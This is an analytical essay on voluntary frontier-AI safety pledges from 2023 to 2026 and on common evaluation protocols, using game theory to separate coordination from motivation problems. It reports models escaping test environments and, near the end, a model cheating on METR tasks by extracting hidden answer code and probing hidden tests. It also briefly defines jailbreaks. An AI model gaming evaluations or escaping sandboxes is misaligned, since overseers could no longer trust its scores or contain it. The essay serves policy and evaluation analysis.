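# Shared AI Safety Evaluation Standards and Voluntary Commitments: Coordination or Motivation Problems?

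## The arrangements and the question about them

Companies that build advanced AI models have tried to limit the dangers without new laws, by working with governments and outside testers on common testing methods and by making joint public promises about their own conduct. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Between July 2023 and December 2026, such companies backed at least five joint pledges, three of them within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. How much either kind of agreement can achieve depends on why the companies were not already doing what they agreed to do.

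### Tests, frameworks, protocols and pledges

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or how well the safeguards around it work. For example, to test whether a model could break into computer systems, an evaluator gives it hacking tools and an isolated practice network, tells it to take over a particular machine, and records how often it succeeds. Other evaluations cover help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model's tendency to deceive the people who supervise it.

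An evaluation's result depends not only on the model but also on which tools the evaluator provides, how long they let the model work, how many attempts they allow, and whether they switch off its safeguards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success at each attempt at a task. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%, while one who allows ten and counts any success among them will report about 65%.

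A safety framework is a document in which a company states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company writes the framework itself and can change it. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. If an evaluation shows that a model is good enough at hacking to trigger safeguards, the framework might call for restricting who can use the model or guarding its files more closely against theft.

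A common evaluation protocol is a procedure that several developers or evaluators agree to use for testing models and reporting the results. In the example above, it would fix the number of attempts. A voluntary pledge is a public promise about safety conduct that no law obliges the company to make. A company can follow either one without the other. It could follow a protocol fully, publish an alarming result and still release the model, because the protocol covers only testing and reporting. Another company could keep a promise to test its models by using its own test, whose results outsiders could not compare with those of other companies.

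Real documents often mix protocols and pledges. For example, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. This is the beginning of a protocol, although so far it is only a promise to make one. The developers who signed also promised to have mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training and internal use, which is an ordinary pledge.

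### Five pledges, 2023 to 2026

The first of the five came out of negotiations with the Biden administration. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments: to test models before release, partly with outside experts; to share information about risks; to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns) from theft; to let outsiders report vulnerabilities; to develop ways of marking AI-generated content; to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do; to research risks to society; and to build AI that helps with large social problems. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. No Chinese developer took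 part, and neither did xAI, which Elon Musk had announced only days before the first seven signed. Researchers have since scored the signatories' conduct against the commitments.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies signed at first. Those from outside the United States included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Nvidia and a few others joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The signatories promised more than companies had in 2023. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

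The next one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came more than two years later, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The magazine's list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which were both among the first seven companies in 2023.

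Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

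Even the list of governments is uncertain. The Dutch government's version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and drops Sakana AI. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati newspaper report, leaders of eight countries attended besides France, and these nine countries are the same nine as on the Dutch list. Either three governments signed late, which is possible since the declaration stayed open to new endorsements, or the Dutch government mistakenly counted attendees as signatories. The wording also varies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the matters on which the participants wanted immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

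The developers also heavily qualified their promises in Paris. They agreed to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changed nothing could fairly claim to have kept that promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

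The most recent pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the loosest. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, launched the principles on 4 December 2026, after King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and further confidential talks followed. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reported that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The drafters wrote that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, which leaves governments to set the hardest limits.

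Accounts differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. The difference matters little in practice because there is no enforcement or reporting requirement. Neither account mentions Meta or xAI, though neither claims to give a complete list.

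The table below compares nine of the companies across the five pledges. In the last column, "yes" means LaCasse listed the company as a signatory.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
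| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Attended launch |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI backed all five arrangements. The gaps in the other companies' support are weak evidence about safety. Google and Meta accepted outside assessment at the White House but did not take part in Paris, so an objection to outside assessment itself is unlikely to have been their reason.

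### The White House Accord

The Accord is the only one of the three 2026 pledges for which the companies have since accepted dates. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The text is one page long, with the signatures on a second. Its core is four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted at length.

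The first layer consists of internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

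The auditor assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company whose controls work perfectly but were designed to meet too low a standard.

The signatories write that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" have the four layers of controls, never that they "shall". Republic World's reporter paraphrased this as a mandate, which is too strong. The signatories are firmer at the end, where they say that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law and that, required or not, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A fair reading is that the companies made a real promise to take steps that are worded as recommendations.

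The Accord has no legal weight, though the president called it "morally binding", according to Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The legal commentary in National Law Review adds that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no certification, no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods, and no duty to publish what the auditors find. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes the lack of a common auditor or a single testing methodology. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the Accord, like the Paris declaration, promises a protocol but does not contain one.

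According to Eastland, Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to having independent evaluators before they came to the White House. For those two companies, the third layer mostly repeated an existing promise, and anything new in it applied to the other signatories.

The deadlines came on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now replacing xAI. According to CNA's (2026) summary of the White House's statement, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent board committee is to meet and review its compliance with the Accord.

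LaCasse, following the news site Semafor, described these deadlines as binding, but the White House's wording is more mixed. In the passages that CNA quoted, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim to" meet the date for the board review. LaCasse also reported that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company will face for missing a deadline. Each company's own directors will be the first to judge whether it has complied.

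### What the companies lack

A company might not already have had, say, a competent outside auditor looking at its models for two quite different reasons. The first is mainly a lack of shared knowledge and a shared method. The company may have wanted an audit but not known what a good audit of an AI model consists of, or it may have seen little use in an audit whose results nobody could compare with a rival's. In that case, once the developers settle on a method, each has its own reasons to use it, so agreement is most of the solution.

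Or the company may have understood what an audit would involve and preferred to avoid what might follow from it. National Law Review noted that a company can have enormous financial incentives to release a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks. Suppose an auditor reports a serious fault two weeks before a launch, while a competitor is about to release a similar model. A better testing method would make the fault clearer but give the company no new reason to wait. If companies lack a reason to comply, agreeing on standards does not solve the problem. The reason has to come from a customer who insists, a law, an insurer, or confidence that the competitor will wait too.

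The problem may be coordination for some commitments and motivation for others. Reporting test results in a common format costs a company little, and the company may benefit when others do the same. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

The answer also determines what is worth measuring. If developers lack a shared method, the useful figures are how many have adopted the protocol and how closely two evaluators agree when they apply it to the same model. Signatures then predict conduct fairly well, because nobody gains by signing and doing otherwise. If developers lack a reason to comply, the number of signatures reveals very little, and so does a record of compliance when complying is easy. For example, a company that has promised not to release models above some level of danger, and has not yet built one, has a perfect record that is no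 evidence of whether it would keep the promise. The useful evidence is what companies did when keeping a promise required a sacrifice, and the wording that governs those situations: how precise it is, how easily the company can withdraw, whether an outsider could detect a breach, and what consequences a breach would have.

Nearly all the milestones of 3 December are easy ones. By February 2027, an observer with the facts will be able to check for a team, an auditor, a set of standards and a committee meeting. Missing one of these would be a bad sign, because they cost little for firms of this size. But a company that meets them all will still be free to release a model against its auditor's advice, since the Accord has no rule on what a board must do when the auditor finds a serious problem.

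## Information, coordination and motivation problems told apart

Whether a company would release a model against its auditor's advice depends on what it stands to gain or lose, and often on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can represent this in a table of the options open to two companies. Each cell gives both companies' payoffs, with company A's first. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for a company, counting profit, reputation, legal risk and anything else its managers care about. The numbers below are only illustrative.

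### Four payoff tables

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model. Each can add a safeguard, which takes time and annoys some customers, and so lowers the payoff from a successful release from 4 to 3. If a model has a hidden fault, releasing it without the safeguard pays 0. This table gives the payoffs when both models have the fault:

| | B adds the safeguard | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
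| **A adds the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **A leaves it out** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each company would do better to add the safeguard, whatever the other does, but neither knows about the fault. A company that puts the chance of a fault at 10% expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from leaving the safeguard out, which is more than the 3 it expects from adding it, so it leaves it out. It would add the safeguard only if it put the chance above 25%. This is an information problem because the parties would act well if they knew the facts. A test that finds the fault is enough to solve it, without any agreement between the companies.

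Now suppose both companies want to test their models, and each has its own protocol. They both gain if they use the same one, because customers and regulators can then compare the results. But the company whose protocol they choose avoids having to switch.

| | B uses protocol A | B uses protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses protocol A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses protocol B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both companies use protocol A, company B gets 2. It would have preferred its own protocol, but it would get only 1 by switching back alone, so it stays. In a coordination problem like this one, the parties gain by matching each other's choice, and none gains by departing once they match. The arrangement is then self-enforcing, meaning that the parties' own interests sustain it without an outside penalty. The difficulty is in reaching a match, since each company may hold out for its own protocol and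 both may end up with 1.

Some practices are burdensome enough that a company will adopt them only if its rivals do. Full testing might delay a release by weeks. If both companies test, both are delayed, and customers come to trust both products. If only one tests, it loses sales to the other.

| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

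A company that is sure its rival will test does best to test too, since 4 is more than 3. A company that is sure its rival will skip does best to skip, since 2 is more than 0. This is an assurance problem, a coordination problem in which each party will do the costly thing only if it is confident enough that the others will. How confident it must be follows from the table. Let *p* be the chance, in company A's opinion, that B will test:

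- Testing pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Skipping pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 on average.

Testing has a higher expected payoff than skipping when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or when *p*, the probability that the other company tests, is above 2/3. If two companies are each 60% sure that the other will test, both will skip and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both tested.

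The same calculation works for any payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to identify five things that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, which is *p*. The other four are changes to the payoffs, and in this table a one-point change in any of them lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. The payoff could rise from 4 to 5 for testing together or from 0 to 1 for testing alone, or it could fall from 3 to 2 for skipping while the other tests or from 2 to 1 for skipping together. So people who want more testing can work on the payoffs as well as on trust, for example by making it less harmful for a company to be the only one that tests.

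For the last table, suppose both companies have promised to hold back any finished model with a serious fault. Defecting means releasing such a model anyway.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and −1 by complying. So defecting is better for A whatever it believes about B. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* − 1 from complying and 3*p* + 1 from defecting, a difference of 2 − *p*. More trust narrows this gap, but even at complete trust (*p* = 1) a gap of 1 remains. Both companies therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a motivation problem, in which a party gains by not complying even when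 it is sure that all others will comply.

In a worse kind of motivation problem, which game theorists call Deadlock, the companies also prefer mutual defection to mutual compliance. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, because two players get 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Companies in that position have no reason to want the promise kept, even by everyone, and would sign it only for show.

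### The question that separates them

A group of companies has a motivation problem rather than a coordination problem if a company would still depart from the agreement when certain that all the others complied. In the protocol and assurance tables it would not, because its payoff would drop to 1 in the first and from 4 to 3 in the second. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, because its payoff would rise from 3 to 4.

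To answer the separating question, an observer needs to know only which of two outcomes the company prefers, so the order of the payoffs in the tables is enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes the view that countries should race to build AI as capable as people, warns against putting much weight on the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The 2/3 threshold, however, depends on how large the payoffs are.

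A company can also fail to comply because it is unable to. Suppose a small developer has promised to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It wants to run the test and knows what the test involves, but it cannot find a biologist qualified to judge the answers. Compliance by its rivals, a better protocol or a stronger reason to comply would not help, because the developer needs people, money or time. In the tables, the row for complying would be missing.

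This case can look just like a motivation problem, because the developer departs from the agreement while everyone else complies. An observer should therefore check whether the developer was able to comply before asking the separating question. The observer should also check whether the developer's earlier choices made it unable to comply. If it could have hired a biologist last year but spent the money on a faster launch, the separating question applies to that choice.

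Askell and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a company unintentionally defects by spending very little on safety because it fails to foresee the consequences. This is closer to an information problem, since the company could have spent more and would have if it had known the consequences.

### Where the distinction comes from

Political scientists worked out the distinction for agreements between states, which have no government above them to enforce what they sign. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, described two situations in which states do better by deciding jointly. In one, they all want to avoid some outcome but disagree about which alternative to settle on. They need coordination, which is self-enforcing and can come from conventions. In the other, each state pursues its own interest and all end up worse off than they could have been. They need what Stein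 called collaboration, with ways to detect cheating and ensure compliance.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, recounts Stein's examples of coordination and collaboration. The coordination examples were product standards and the rules for radio and air traffic. The collaboration examples were the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up a market. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, complained that scholars tended to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and argued that coordination problems have different properties and lead to different kinds of institutions.

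Stein added that parties to the same agreement can have different problems: some may gain by defecting whatever the others do, while others would comply if they could count on everyone else. This also applies to AI companies. A rich developer might happily delay a release if its rivals did too, while one short of cash would release its model regardless. Only the developer short of cash needs to be constrained, but the rich one needs evidence that the constraint works.

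The payoffs in these problems are those of the parties, not of society. Companies that dominate a market would rather fix prices than compete, but everyone else is better off if they fail to cooperate. Similarly, two AI companies could settle on an undemanding test that suits them both. This would solve their coordination problem, and neither would have a reason to abandon the test, but the public would have a poor test.

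Fearon objected to sorting agreements into one type or the other. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and the parties disagree about which is best, so they must first bargain over the terms. Once they agree, they usually have some temptation to cheat. On his account, most cooperation therefore begins with a problem like the protocol table and continues with one like the prisoner's dilemma. The White House Accord fits this description, since its signatories have yet to develop common standards and will then have to keep to them. Fearon's objection is a good reason to ask the separating question about each stage of an agreement and each promise in it, rather than once about the whole.

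Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, applied this kind of analysis to AI companies. They argued that competition could lead companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like, and called this a collective action problem. They broadened an older definition, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, to require only that each party believes it gains by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore also covers companies in the assurance table that do not trust each other enough. They distinguished the two games, noting that the assurance game, which they call by its usual name, the Stag Hunt, is easier to solve. Any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not true.

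Other writers use these terms more loosely. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) uses "coordination failures" for situations in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Under the definitions used here, those are motivation problems. A reader who took the phrase literally might expect an agreement among the companies to solve them.

### Three hard cases

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose a company discovers one that also works on a rival's model. The rival has an information problem, because it would fix the weakness if it knew about it. But the discoverer has to decide whether to tell the rival. Suppose a company gains 3 points from receiving such a report and loses 1 from sending one, because of the staff time and the embarrassment of admitting that its own model was vulnerable. If both companies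 share what they find, each gets 2, but a company that keeps quiet while the other shares gets 3. Sharing is then a prisoner's dilemma, although the temptation to keep quiet is small.

However, the sender may benefit too, because a scandal about one company's model could damage the whole industry. If that benefit is worth 2, a company that shares gets 4 when the other shares and 1 when it does not, while a company that keeps quiet gets 3 and 0. Each company then does better by sharing, whether or not the other shares, so there is no longer a motivation problem. Classifying a sharing problem therefore requires knowing whether the sender gains more than it loses by sharing.

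Publishing an unfavourable result is harder to classify. Suppose a company finds that its model gives more help with biological weapons than it had expected. If no other company publishes such results, publishing would make this one look uniquely dangerous, so it has a good reason to keep quiet. If all the others did publish, its best choice would depend on whether outsiders knew about the test. If they knew, they might assume that a missing result was even worse than the real one, so the company would do better to publish and would have an assurance problem. If they didn't know, the company could hide the result and look as safe as its rivals, or safer, which would make this a motivation problem. A rule that companies announce their tests in advance could turn the motivation problem into an assurance problem without the threat of a penalty.

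Delaying a release looks like the clearest motivation problem of the three if being first is valuable, because a company that is sure its rivals will wait could launch first and take their customers. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may not be valuable, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and from how customers reacted. Their argument applies only where the advantage of being first is at least moderate. If the advantage is smaller than what the company expects to lose by releasing a faulty model, it will wait as long as it is sure the others will. The length of the delay also matters. The same company might keep a promise to wait two weeks, because launching early would gain it little, but break a promise to wait a year.

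### Several problems in one arrangement

The outside audit in the White House Accord could involve all of these problems. The companies may not know how to audit an AI model well, which is an information problem. They may all want a common method but each prefer the one closest to its own practice, which is a coordination problem. Each may be willing to open its systems to an auditor only if its rivals do the same, which is an assurance problem. If the auditor then finds a serious fault just before a launch, the company may gain by ignoring it, which is a motivation problem. And if there are too few competent auditors, some companies will be unable to comply however much they want to. Progress on one problem does not imply progress on the rest. For example, the companies could agree on an excellent method, all hire auditors, and still release models that the auditors had warned them about.

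Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap when they built *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations. They associate standard-setting with coordination games, the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt, and races for better capabilities with the prisoner's dilemma. But when they used a language model to screen 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks, it classified 604 as involving strategic interaction and matched those to about three of six possible games each, on average. That average probably overstates the overlap, because they designed the matching to be inclusive.

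In a smaller but more informative check in the same study, two people sorted 30 of the finished scenarios by game and agreed on 26. The scenarios include what each side stands to gain and lose. People can usually recognise the game once somebody has described the payoffs, so the hard part is finding out what the payoffs are.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a real company has a coordination problem or a motivation problem. Two companies that skip testing because they distrust each other look the same from outside as two that would skip it anyway. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) warned that deciding which game the parties are playing may be as hard as solving it, and that analysts are tempted to infer the payoffs from the outcome. For example, someone might conclude from a broken promise that the company had a motivation problem, then use that problem to explain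 why it broke the promise. This reasoning is circular and would fit any broken promise.

Companies' own statements are not much help either. A company that intends to release its model regardless has a reason to claim that it would wait if its rivals did, because the claim shifts the blame to them. Better evidence comes from how the company acted when its rivals visibly complied, and from estimates of what complying would have cost it, such as revenue lost during a delay.

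### Whether better information can remove a motivation problem

A company's payoffs depend partly on what it believes about risk. One could therefore object that if companies defect because they underestimate the danger to themselves, what looks like a motivation problem is an information problem, and better testing could solve it.

The prisoner's dilemma table shows how this could happen. Suppose a company learns that releasing a faulty model might cause a costly accident. Its expected loss, *L*, is the chance of the accident multiplied by the cost to the company. Defecting now yields 4 − *L* if the other company complies and 1 − *L* if it does not, while the payoffs from complying stay at 3 and −1.

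- If *L* is below 1, defecting still pays more whatever the other does.
- If *L* is between 1 and 2, the company does best to comply when the other complies and to defect when the other defects, so it has an assurance problem.
- If *L* is above 2, complying pays more whatever the other does.

A 10% chance of losing 15 gives an *L* of 1.5. If a company that had thought its model harmless saw convincing evidence of a risk that size, it would no longer want to defect when its rival complied.

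Several writers make this argument about countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race is so dangerous that it resembles an assurance problem more than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the game depends on the estimated risk of catastrophe and the gap between the two sides' capabilities. Under some conditions racing is the only stable outcome, and under others both sides would rather pause but each has to trust the other to do so. Askell and colleagues accept a version of this argument for companies, and say that correcting mistaken beliefs can solve the problem when those beliefs cause it.

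Even so, a catastrophe that would ruin both companies makes trust between them more necessary. If a single reckless release would cause the whole loss *L* for everyone, a company that expects its rival to release anyway can't prevent that loss by holding back. It has an assurance problem however large *L* is.

The main reply to the objection is that *L* counts only what the company itself would lose. Askell and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI may fall on people outside the company who are not its customers, and that a company cannot lose more than it can pay. If a company is worth 15, an accident that costs the rest of the world 1,000 still costs the company at most 15. Learning about the 1,000 will change its choice only to the extent that its managers care about other people. Many of them may, but testing the model cannot give them that motive.

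Information can also make cooperation harder. Haggard and Simmons noted that new knowledge may expose new incentives to defect. A company that believed *L* was 1.5 and then learns from a careful evaluation that it is only 0.5 goes from an assurance problem to a prisoner's dilemma.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that the information would also have to be very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten people bought chips for a common pool. Each person could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups reached it.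 When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, 40% did. When the range was 140 to 160 or wider, none did.

The prices explain most of this, because reaching even 140 chips requires buying some expensive ones. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1 in 20, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. The €0.05 return brings the chip's value to €0.80, but it costs €1, so each player does better to let the others buy it. If the range were 10 chips, the same chip would be worth about €1.55. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the general point that a known threshold can make cutting emissions a coordination game, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

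Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a longer game in which some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent disaster, and narrowing it to within 30% did not help. They also note that players in earlier experiments contributed about what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, but less when they did not.

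The games were small, with only ten groups in each condition, and the players were not companies with shareholders and products to sell. Still, the players knew exactly what a disaster would cost them and that there was a threshold to find, an advantage AI companies lack. Evaluations of AI models are far from locating a dangerous level of capability to within 10%.

The objection is therefore right about some companies and wrong about others. To account for it, the separating question becomes whether a company would comply if it were certain that its rivals comply and had good evidence about the risks to itself. If so, it had an information or assurance problem, however selfish its earlier conduct looked. If not, it has a motivation problem that more testing will not solve.

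## What common evaluation protocols solve

Even companies that want to compare test results may be unable to, because two tests with the same name can differ in a detail that affects scores more than the difference between the models does. A common evaluation protocol fixes such details in advance.

### What a protocol has to fix

Suppose two developers each report that their model passed a test for biological weapons risk. One asked its model exam questions about pathogens, while the other tested whether untrained people could use its model to plan laboratory work. Both reports may be accurate, but they concern different threats, so nobody could use them to rank the models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only general microbiology knowledge, and that some hacking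 exercises may test only puzzle-solving.

Developers also have to settle what kind of claim a test supports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims that a model can do something when testers try hard to elicit it, that one model outperforms another under equal conditions, and that safeguards withstand a capable attacker. A test that suits one claim can mislead about another. For example, a comparison under equal conditions may understate what a model can do if it leaves out a tool the model needs to do its best.

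Two tests of the same ability can disagree if they use different tasks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time people need for it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and retested the same models. According to its update, the estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4. On the old tasks, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of about 2.1. On the new tasks, the ratio was about 1.5. METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the tasks may not explain the whole shift.

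The testing software includes a harness, which connects the model to its tools, stores its earlier work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. An evaluator with a simpler harness would have measured weaker performance. The evaluator's access to the model also affects the results, because if safeguards make the model refuse a hacking task, its score partly measures refusals.

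Evaluators also differ in elicitation, the effort they spend on drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI cites a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound. OpenAI also suggested reporting the expected cost of a success. At $50 per attempt, even a 2% success rate means that a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

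The same behaviour can look safe or unsafe depending on the scoring rule. Many safety tests send a model single prompts and count how often it refuses. Anthropic prefers to simulate whole conversations and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate, as Business Standard reported in November 2026. A model that gives a bad reply 2% of the time would pass 98% of single-prompt tests but only about 82% of ten-reply conversations, if the replies are independent.

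For some measures, a protocol also needs a human baseline, a record of how people do on the same tasks. METR times professionals and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the measure's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would lengthen the human times by about 25%, and added that top engineers would have been faster than the people METR hired. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more strongly that METR relied on a tiny, biased sample of its peers. This objection matters more for judging whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability than for comparing two models on the same baseline, because an error in the human times moves both models' scores in the same direction.

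A reader can check these choices only if the report states them. OpenAI recommended that evaluators describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation and their checks for distortions, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data. Reports should also include margins of error. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which included the previous leader's estimate of about half as long. Errors partly cancel when two models attempt the same tasks, but a common protocol still cannot reliably rank models whose results are close.

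### One model, three scores

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule alone can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes on half its attempts. The model usually finishes much faster.

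METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Evaluators run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success to the time people need. If a person needs *t* hours for a task and the model's time horizon is *h* hours, such a curve has the form:

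chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when the task length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*. If β is 1, the chance is two-thirds on a task half as long as the horizon and one-third on a task twice as long.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this hard to estimate because it often cheated. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score.

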